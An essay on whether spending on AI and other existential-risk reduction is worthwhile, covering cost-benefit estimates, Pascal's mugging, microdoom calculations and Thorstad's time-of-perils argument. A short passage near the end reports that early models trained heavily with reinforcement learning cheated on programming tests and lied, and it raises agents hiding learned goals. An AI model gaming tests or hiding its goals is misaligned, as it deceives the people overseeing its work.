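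Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three, including better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

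Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population. With 330 million Americans, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the low end of the range the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

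These assumptions about the value of lives and the discount rate are cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points a better estimate. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

The 0.1 points are harder to defend, and Shulman and Thornley admit they don't have room to do it fully. Instead they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what people know about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so their lower estimate leaves little margin for error.

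A second argument for the pandemic measures has better evidence. Pandemics as damaging as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes, so the case for the AI part of the package depends entirely on forecasts and judgement.

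Shulman and Thornley allow only a small amount for AI safety and governance, up to $10 billion over the decade. This spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by just 0.0015 percentage points. It comes to at most $1 billion a year on average, which is less than philanthropists expect to give in 2026. Their analysis therefore strongly supports spending the first few billion dollars of public money, if private donors wouldn't provide it anyway, but it doesn't support spending close to 1% of GDP on AI.

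### Several catastrophes at once

Analysing each programme separately works when the programmes are small. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why it can fail for large ones. In the paper's example, a society faces two catastrophes, each of which will halve its consumption at some future date unless it acts. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and at that date. The society would be willing to pay 40% to prevent one of them, so each programme passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

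Consumption is 1 today, and people get less from each extra unit as they grow richer. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as minus the sum of 1/consumption today and 1/consumption later, so numbers closer to zero are better:

- If the society prevents neither catastrophe, it consumes 1 today and 0.25 later. Welfare is −5.
- If it prevents one, it consumes 0.65 today and 0.325 later. Welfare is −4.62.
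- If it prevents both, it consumes about 0.42 at both dates. Welfare is −4.73.

The society should prevent exactly one catastrophe. Paying to prevent the first makes people poorer, so a further sacrifice would hurt more. It also makes their future less bleak, so preventing the second is worth less to them. They would now pay at most 33% to prevent the second, which costs 35%.

Even starting with the most valuable project can be a mistake. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, a society facing three catastrophes does best to prevent only the second and third, although preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If the society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, and preventing all three would be better than preventing the first alone.

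People who pay to reduce one risk have less left to spend on reducing another. An AI programme costing $10 billion is too small for this to matter, but it does matter for one that takes 15.8% of GDP, the best level of spending in Jones's original baseline. If a second, identical risk existed, the best spending on each would fall to about 12.5% of GDP.

The risk of other catastrophes can also change how much preventing an AI catastrophe is worth. In Martin and Pindyck's example, a society would pay 33% of its income to prevent a catastrophe if it faced no others, but 40% if it also faced a second one. The second catastrophe would leave people poorer, so they would place more value on what they would lose in the first. Risks of extinction have the opposite effect. If a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe saves 10% fewer lives on average.

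## Whether a small chance of making a difference is a Pascal's mugging

The AI spending that Shulman and Thornley discuss would be worth its cost if it had about a 1-in-67,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A single researcher or donor usually has a much smaller chance of preventing one. Some critics say that anyone who gives up a career or their savings for such a chance has fallen for a Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit seems to justify a large sacrifice.

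The name comes from the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7.6 trillion layers. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

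The stranger is almost certainly lying, but his threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. Under one standard formalisation of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is, and adding another arrow to the number in his threat hardly lengthens the description. Even if the probability had millions of zeros after the decimal point, the expected number of deaths would be unimaginably large. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he couldn't find a satisfactory rule that explained why, and he worried that an AI system designed to maximise expected value would pay.

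*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, and promises to bring back 2,000 times as much the next day. Pascal replies that he might believe a smaller promise, but doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. This is a good answer as long as the probability that the mugger will pay falls faster than the promised sum grows.

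The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and gets Pascal to agree that there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance the mugger will deliver whatever he promises. Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Because Pascal had given every promise the same probability, however large the promise, the mugger only had to promise enough.

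### Ten quadrillion future lives

People came to associate the puzzle with work on AI partly because of another of Bostrom's calculations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimated how many future lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could live on it. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would therefore be worth 100 million lives.

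Bostrom's less cautious estimate assumes that future minds could run on computers, which puts the number of possible lives at 10⁵² or more. He concludes that even if this estimate has a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his inputs actually gives 10³⁰. An error by a factor of ten billion doesn't change the conclusion, which suggests that almost no evidence about a project's effectiveness could change it either.

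In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), the mugger no longer appeals to magic, but instead leads Pascal through the same estimate of 10 quadrillion future people. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such figures are inflated, but a mugger could still ask for money based on much smaller ones.

### God's coin

People who work on AI risk often argue that their work can't be a Pascal's mugging, because p(doom) is high. In April 2026 Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the cost-benefit analysis above, proposed a thought experiment to show that this argument fails.

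Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time, and that everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make the coin land heads, and will if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he's telling the truth is one in a bajillion. He reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

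Hardly anyone would hand over the wallet after hearing this. The stranger is right about the risk, but his offer is suspicious because paying him is so unlikely to help. It would make a difference only if he has the power he claims and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, which is half a chance in a bajillion. Raising the probability of hell from 50% to 100% would only double that chance.

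The story would work just as well without God if a stranger in an alley claimed he could use magic to deflect an asteroid that had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth. The reply that AI risk isn't a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high assumes that if p(doom) is high, the chance that you can avert doom is high too. That isn't true in general, since the volcano had a 10% chance of erupting and nobody could stop it.

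A high p(doom) does answer a different objection, that AI catastrophe is very unlikely and people take it seriously only because so much is at stake. It may also be enough in arguments about public policy. People who say that AI risk is too high to be a mugging are often discussing what the world or the US government should do, and they assume that either could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepts that this assumption is uncontroversial enough to leave unstated. The assumption seems more plausible for the major powers acting together than for the United States alone, which could restrict its own companies but would need other countries to restrict theirs.

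Thornley thinks it's also wrong to call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, because one person's chance of averting a catastrophe isn't that small. Most people are at most about four steps of acquaintance from a president or the head of an AI company. This shows that a route to influence exists, but it is weak evidence of how often a message sent along it changes a decision. Many millions of people are equally close to the same few leaders, so most of them can't have a large chance of changing the outcome.

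### Adding up small contributions

The chance that a single vote decides a national election may be one in many millions. A pilot who skips one engine-failure drill will almost certainly never need it. Few people would say that voters or careful pilots are falling for a Pascal's mugging, because many votes together decide elections and many drills together keep aircraft safe.

In *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, Wiblin (2015) makes this comparison with voting and malaria research. Suppose that 10,000 researchers would together lower the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point. On average, each would have a one in a million chance of making the difference, but together they would save 80 million expected lives. If they all stayed away because a one in a million chance seemed too small, they would save none of those lives.

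Payments to the stranger don't add up in this way. If he has no magic powers, handing over a million wallets achieves no more than handing over one. Small contributions add up to a large effect only if they don't all depend on the same unlikely assumption.

Suppose thousands of missiles are available to deflect an asteroid, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the chances are independent, launching 5,000 gives a 99.3% chance of success. But if they all use the same guidance system, which has a one in 1,000 chance of working, launching 5,000 is barely better than launching one. AI safety research is probably somewhere in between. Different groups try different methods, but if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, many of those methods will fail together.

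### Estimates for one person

A microdoom is a one in a million chance of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average.

The unit comes with a simple model of what one more worker achieves. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that increasing the field to 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in all, and that returns are logarithmic. One more person then removes:

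20% × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.005%

This is 49 microdooms, or nearly 400,000 lives. The field has grown since then. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) counts about 1,100 people, and with that number the same formula gives about 16 microdooms.

In another version of the model, the 350 people already lower the risk by 10 percentage points between them, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The average is then 286 microdooms each, but the median is only 31, so the average can mislead someone deciding whether to join. It also describes existing workers, and one more person may have a different effect.

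The weakest assumption is the risk reduction of 10 or 20 points. Nobody derived these figures from evidence about what safety research does, and the result is proportional to them. If a field of 100,000 people could lower the risk by only 0.2 points, the first model would give half a microdoom.

For an illustrative estimate, Wiblin assumes a 10% chance that people create a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work would solve the safety problem. He assumes that a team of five would contribute 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying by the 10% gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference. Each member's share is a fifth of that, which is 0.006%, or 60 microdooms. At the time, five people would have increased the total effort by about 20%, so the same calculation would give a much lower figure today.

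Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, tried to set a lower bound by choosing a sceptical value for every input. The estimate uses a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and assumes that doubling the research done so far would remove 5% of that risk. A new graduate would contribute about 1.7 years of average research to a total of 15,000 before human-level AI arrives, and would have a 30% chance of doing something nobody else would have done. Multiplying these together gives about 0.02 microdooms averted, which is equivalent to saving 150 of the people now alive in expectation. Hazem also counts future generations, and concludes that the career is worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities.

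The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of them pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%, which would multiply the result by 33. A mistake in the 5% would be much harder to find, because Hazem took it from a comment on an earlier estimate and knows of nobody who has measured it.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) gives two cases in which the expected benefit per researcher differs by a factor of 1,000. In the low case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 1%. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%. The calculation treats extinction as certain without the research, so a 1% reduction in the risk is a reduction of one percentage point. If the risk were 10%, both results would be a tenth as large.

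| Estimate | Assumed effect of the wider effort | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | 0.03 points from a team of five | 60 |
| Logarithmic model | 20 points from a field of 100,000 | 49 |
| Linear version of the same model | 10 points from a field of 10,000 | 10 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle case | 2.5 points from 2,500 people | 10 |
| Hazem | 0.04 points from doubling all past research | 0.02 |
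| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case | 0.01 points from 10,000 people | 0.01 |

All of these estimates start with a guess about a large effort and divide it among the people involved. An earlier online calculator, based on a method of Cotton-Barratt's, asked users to do the same. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, which introduced it, suggests one in 10 billion as a benchmark for a person's chance of averting a catastrophe. There are fewer than 10 billion people, and together they may have a large influence over the future. Someone whose chance is much lower than the benchmark can therefore probably find a better use for their share of that influence. Even the lowest estimate in the table is 100 times the benchmark.

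### Estimates for a grant

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the effect of money instead of labour. They assume a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they report from experts. They then suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would lower that risk to 0.099% or less, which would avert at least 10 microdooms. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind.

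At that rate, a $10,000 donation to AI safety has a one in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, so on average it saves 0.8 lives among people alive today. The same money spent on bed nets against malaria saves about 2.5. The donation to AI safety does more good only if preventing the catastrophe would save more than about 25 billion lives, which requires counting people who aren't born yet. But if the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the donation saves eight people alive today on average and does more good than the bed nets even without counting future people.

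The two kinds of estimate are hard to reconcile. If one extra worker averts 49 microdooms, as in the logarithmic model, they reduce the risk as much as $4.9 billion does in Greaves and MacAskill's model. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is a deliberate lower bound, which explains part of the gap, but a funder who accepted both estimates would consider any realistic salary worth paying.

### The chance of causing harm

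In Thornley's story, the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing. Work on AI can also make a catastrophe more likely, for example by making the technology easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Thornley agrees that people should weigh their chance of causing doom along with their chance of averting it.

None of the estimates in the table subtracts this chance. In a comment on Hazem's post, Yudkowsky writes that all the difficulty lies in "having the sign of your impact be positive", and that even useless work does harm by distracting people. Another commenter cites a calculator from the research group Rethink Priorities. Under its default settings, a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good.

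Suppose a researcher has a 50 in a million chance of determining whether a catastrophe happens. If the effect has a 70% chance of being good, the researcher averts 35 microdooms and causes 15 in expectation, for a net reduction of 20. At 50%, the net effect is zero. At 45%, the work adds a net five microdooms, so the researcher should do something else, however much is at stake.

The same reasoning is one argument for refusing the mugger. He might kill the people if he gets the money, or another being might reward those who refuse, and nobody has evidence that paying helps more often than it hurts. Yudkowsky replies that the chance of helping and the chance of hurting are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake even a tiny difference would decide the matter. With a few billion lives at stake, such a difference matters much less, and evidence about whether a project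 helps or harms can decide the question.

### Three ways to treat tiny probabilities

Some philosophers rank options by expected value however small the probabilities are. Opponents call this fanaticism, because it favors a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome over any certain benefit. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on AI for a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people instead. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections to their view, but reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences.

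*Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes one of these, from an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose someone can save 1,000 lives for certain, or trade this for a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Most people would accept the trade. Each further trade multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to refuse one of the trades, and so judge that saving ten times as many lives isn't worth a slightly lower chance of success.

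A second position is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Petra Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested one in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably differ on the threshold.

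The choice of threshold decides the case for some AI work. Someone who applies it to the chance of personally making a difference would get these verdicts:

- Buffon's threshold is 100 microdooms, so it rules out every career in the table.
- Condorcet's is about seven microdooms. It allows the four highest estimates and rules out the two lowest.
- Monton's allows all of them, and even the $10,000 donation, while still rejecting the one in 10 quadrillion chance that Bostrom's mugger keeps his word.

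A threshold as high as Buffon's is hard to defend for a government. It would rule out Shulman and Thornley's AI spending if the spending had a one in 67,000 chance of making a difference, which is the chance at which it breaks even, although spending at those odds would save at least 75,000 lives worldwide on average.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up events. The probability of an extinction-level pandemic this century may be well above the threshold, even if the probability of one beginning in any particular hour is below it. Ignoring the risk in every hour would mean ignoring the pandemic altogether. Repeated choices raise a similar problem. If crossing a road without looking adds eight in a million to the chance of serious injury, the added risk is small enough to ignore each time under Buffon's threshold, but someone who does it daily for 50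 years has about a 14% chance of being seriously injured.

Kosonen thinks the strongest of three objections to work on existential risk is that the chance of making a difference is so small, and answers it with a case like the asteroid missiles. If each operator ignores the tiny chance that one missile will hit, nobody fires and the asteroid destroys the Earth. A rule that avoids this has to count the chance that the operators succeed together. But then it should also count the chance that everyone working on AI safety makes a difference together, which may be well above the threshold below which the rule ignores chances.

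A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Kosonen's paper, objects that someone who judges actions by their results has no reason to count the combined chance, because nobody can choose for the other operators. This is a fair objection to the repaired rule, but it doesn't help the original one, under which the asteroid still hits. People who accept expected value don't need the repair, since each operator already has a good reason to fire if the missile is cheap and the stakes are high.

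The third position is to limit how much value can be at stake. If no outcome can be worth more than a fixed amount, the mugger can't make up for his low credibility with a larger promise. Suppose the limit is the value of 8 billion lives, about the number of people alive today. The best possible offer from Bostrom's mugger is then worth less than a millionth of a life, and Bostrom's risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth 80 lives instead of 100 million.

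Under this limit, a career that averts 10 microdooms is still worth 80,000 lives, and Hazem's sceptical estimate still comes to 150. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, the $10,000 donation would now do less good than bed nets. A higher limit could make the donation better than bed nets again, and there is no obvious place to set the limit.

For many decisions about AI, the three positions matter less than the estimate of the probability. The low and middle cases in the table differ by a factor of 1,000 because of guesses about how well research works. Some people who call AI safety Pascalian are objecting to these guesses, and would object just as much if the probability were 10%. Astronomers can use the orbits of known asteroids to calculate a one in a trillion chance that a telescope will help prevent an impact, and a funder could reasonably take that number at face value.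 An estimate of 10 microdooms without comparable evidence deserves a large discount. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the career would still save 800 people on average, provided the work lowers the risk at all.

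## How the size of a risk affects what can be done about it

In estimating what one career achieves, Hazem assumed that doubling all past research would remove 5% of the risk of AI catastrophe. Correcting the estimate of the risk from 0.75% to 25% multiplied the result by 33, because the 5% stayed the same. Jones's model also treats the size of a risk and the share of it that people can remove as separate numbers. But a risk may be large because the problem is hard, in which case people can probably remove a smaller share of it.

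### Effort and odds

The odds of a catastrophe are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 50% risk has odds of 1, and a 99% risk has odds of 99. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. Suppose a given amount of work always lowers the log-odds by the same amount, k, wherever they start. The probability p then falls by roughly:

k × p × (1 − p)

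This is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. With k = 0.1, the results are:

| Starting risk | Risk after the work | Absolute risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 points |
| 10% | 9.14% | 0.86 points |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 89.06% | 0.94 points |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.10 points |

Two extra marks on an exam matter a great deal to a student who expects to finish near the pass mark, but hardly at all to one who expects to pass or fail by 40 marks. Alignment might also have a pass mark, if it works only when researchers understand enough by the time dangerous systems arrive, though nobody knows how much is enough. If uncertainty about the gap between what researchers will understand and what they need to understand follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than a normal distribution), each unit of progress cuts the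 odds of failure by the same proportion.

For small risks, the log-odds model gives almost the same result as removing a fixed share of the risk. Under this model, correcting Hazem's mistake would multiply the result by about 26 instead of 33. The difference is much greater for large risks. At a risk of 99%, the same research would remove 0.05 percentage points, whereas removing a fixed share of 5% would lower the risk by nearly 5 points.

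Under the model, people can also agree on how much a piece of research shifts the log-odds of doom and still disagree about its value. Suppose a breakthrough lowers one person's p(doom) from 20% to 10%. The same shift in log-odds would lower another person's from 99% to 97.8%. If everyone alive is at stake, the breakthrough saves an average of 800 million lives by the first person's estimate and about 100 million by the second's.

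According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, he has proposed that people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed should try to maximise the log-odds of survival. Log-odds are a reasonable measure of progress for someone in that position, but a poor guide to choosing between risks. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% improves the log-odds about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, but the first change saves 8 million lives on average and the second saves 1.3 billion.

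The model doesn't fit every intervention. If there were twice as many large asteroids, a survey that found 95% of them would remove twice as much risk. Similarly, a treaty with a one in ten chance of preventing anyone from building dangerous AI would remove about a tenth of the risk, which is 9.9 percentage points if the risk is 99%. Such measures keep the danger from arising, so their effect doesn't depend on how close researchers are to solving the problem.

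Even for research, the figures for very low and very high risks depend on the shape of the curve. With an ordinary bell curve, progress achieves about a fifteenth as much at a risk of 1% as at 50%. With a curve that has very fat tails (the Cauchy distribution), it achieves about a thousandth as much. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these curves, so the model is more reliable for predicting that progress will achieve less at the extremes than for calculating how much less.

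### Three scenarios for alignment

Two people may both put the risk at 50% for quite different reasons. One may think that success depends on how much work people do. The other may think the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. If work lowers the log-odds by 0.1, it removes 2.5 percentage points of risk on the first view but only 0.1 on the second. An estimate of 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that extra work would help much.

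Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
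- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, as Yampolskiy believes, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic expects safety research to have the most impact in intermediate scenarios, where AI risk is neither very low nor very high. Suppose, for illustration, that optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely and carry risks of 5%, 50% and 95%. Work that lowers the log-odds of the risk by 0.1 in each scenario reduces the risk by about 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5 percentage points respectively. The overall risk falls by about 1.1 points, and more than 70% of that reduction comes from the intermediate scenario.

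One objection is that this reasoning encourages people to plan for the convenient case. A researcher may assume that alignment is solvable because the work would be pointless otherwise, then assume for the same reason that there will be enough time and that companies will adopt the solution. A plan that needs five such assumptions, each independent and with an even chance of being true, would help in only one case out of 32. It is still sensible to concentrate on the scenario where work helps most, as long as people remember how likely it is.

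People choosing safety projects also have to count each project's effects in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic argues that some safety research requires the most advanced models, but acknowledges that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Suppose a project lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, raises it from 95% to 99% in the pessimistic one, and has no effect in the optimistic one. If the three are equally likely, the project raises the overall risk by half a percentage point, though someone who looked only at the intermediate scenario would have approved it.

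In a pessimistic scenario, technical research would be less useful, but other interventions might become more useful. Anthropic says its role would then be to gather evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and to alert governments and others who could stop development. If the risk were 95%, a one in ten chance of stopping development would reduce it by 9.5 percentage points, compared with half a point from research in the example.

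Knowing which scenario is the real one would help, but Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios could look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour by today's models can't show whether the real scenario is optimistic or pessimistic. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have grown more capable, though not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also describes most current models as fairly well aligned.

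There is also some evidence against one pessimistic prediction. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike explains that more reinforcement learning could have produced agents that learned goals of their own and hid them. Some early models trained heavily this way behaved worryingly, for instance by cheating on programming tests and lying, but later progress made Leike more confident that the problem is solvable. This evidence is a reason to give somewhat more weight to the optimistic and intermediate scenarios, though methods could still fail once people can no longer check a system's work.

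### Surviving into a dangerous future

The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what would happen afterwards. A civilisation that narrowly avoids extinction this century will have a short future if every later century is just as dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this point in *High risk, low reward* to argue that people who believe existential risk is high should often place less value on reducing it.

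Thorstad starts with a simple model, due to Ord, in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Each century that it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore:

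f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of halving a risk doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long, so both are worth half a century of human life.

An absolute reduction of Δ is worth Δ × v/r, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points gains 0.005v if the risk in every century is 20%, and 0.5v if it is 0.2%, because the lower risk leaves a longer future to save. This is consistent with reading 2, under which equal reductions have equal value only if the same thing is at stake.

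In this model, even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century. That is far less than Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives, but still a lot. If a century is worth about 8 billion lives, removing 1% of the risk is worth 80 million. Thorstad accepts that some projects may benefit people alive today enough to justify their cost, as Shulman and Thornley claim for theirs.

The level of risk matters even more if the value of each century grows over time. Suppose this century is worth v, the next 2v, the one after that 3v, and so on, and each century carries a risk r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth f × v/r, so a 10% relative reduction is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at a risk of 0.2%. Even a permanent improvement may be worth less than people expect. With no growth in value, halving the risk from 20% to 10% in every century raises the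 value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the argument to a $250 billion programme against biological threats. One of the original estimates put the programme's cost at $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20% existential risk per century from all causes, because preventing a pandemic is worth less if something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. He also counts only the reduction in this century's risk. These two changes raise the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for leading global health programmes.

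For the same reason, removing one risk can make removing another more valuable. If humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, each 50%, it has a 25% chance of surviving both. Eliminating one raises this by 25 percentage points, to 50%, and then eliminating the other raises it by 50 points, to 100%.

Thorstad's formula assumes that an effort removes the same share of the risk, f, at every level of risk, though Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that a lower background risk might be harder to reduce. If the log-odds model is right, the share that a given effort removes grows as the risk falls. If we combine that model with Thorstad's formula, a shift of 0.1 in the log-odds would be worth about 0.09v at a constant risk of 1%, 0.05v at 50% and 0.001v at 99%. The same work would therefore be worth most when the risk is low, although it would remove the most percentage points at 50%.

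### The time of perils

The r in v/r is the risk in later centuries, which may differ from the risk in this one. Suppose an intervention halves this century's risk from 20% to 10%. The expected gain is half a century if later centuries also have a 20% risk, but 100 centuries if their risk is only 0.1%. A high p(doom) for the next few decades therefore lowers the value of prevention only if it is a sign that later centuries will be dangerous too.

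Many people who worry about existential risk expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has dangerous technology but hasn't yet learned to control it. If it survives, its risk falls to a low level and stays there. Thorstad calculates what a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

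| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Reducing a risk now is very valuable only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving to Monday and good reason to spend money on improving those odds. The second will almost certainly die during the year, and might do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

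Thorstad finds the usual arguments for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. One is that humanity will grow wiser, perhaps by learning to act as a single community. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so counting everyone else's interests too would make safety less than seven times as important to them. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that could explain.

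Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts natural risks at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people in the model get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, when the largest risks probably come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids could be used to direct one towards the Earth. Each country would also prefer others to pay for safety, so spending may fall well short of the best amount.

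Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, and doesn't assess the idea. In the comments on *Summary*, a digest of the paper, a reader called Larks objects that AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to end, since an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent every other catastrophe. Another commenter, titotal, replies that this depends on an almost godlike AI arriving soon, and that this claim is too large to settle in the same paper.

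Wei Dai argues in the same discussion that risk should fall once a civilisation has developed nearly all the technology it can, because it could then defend itself against every known danger and no new invention would surprise it. The risk would stay high only if some danger, such as vacuum decay, had no practical defence, and Wei Dai puts the chance of this at perhaps 20%. But another commenter thinks AI could remain a danger in every century, because people would have to keep control of systems more capable than they are.

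*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* responds that even a small chance of a safe future makes preventing a catastrophe very valuable. If there is a 10% chance that civilisation can make extinction almost impossible, and a 10% chance that it would avoid every other catastrophe before then, these odds reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe only a hundredfold. That reduction hardly matters if as many as 10⁵² future lives are at stake.

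Even a small chance that the risk will fall sharply after this century can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. A 10% relative reduction in this century's risk is then worth about 2.1v on average, where v is the value of one century. That is 21 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. If the chance of the fall is one in 10,000, the same reduction is worth only 0.12v.

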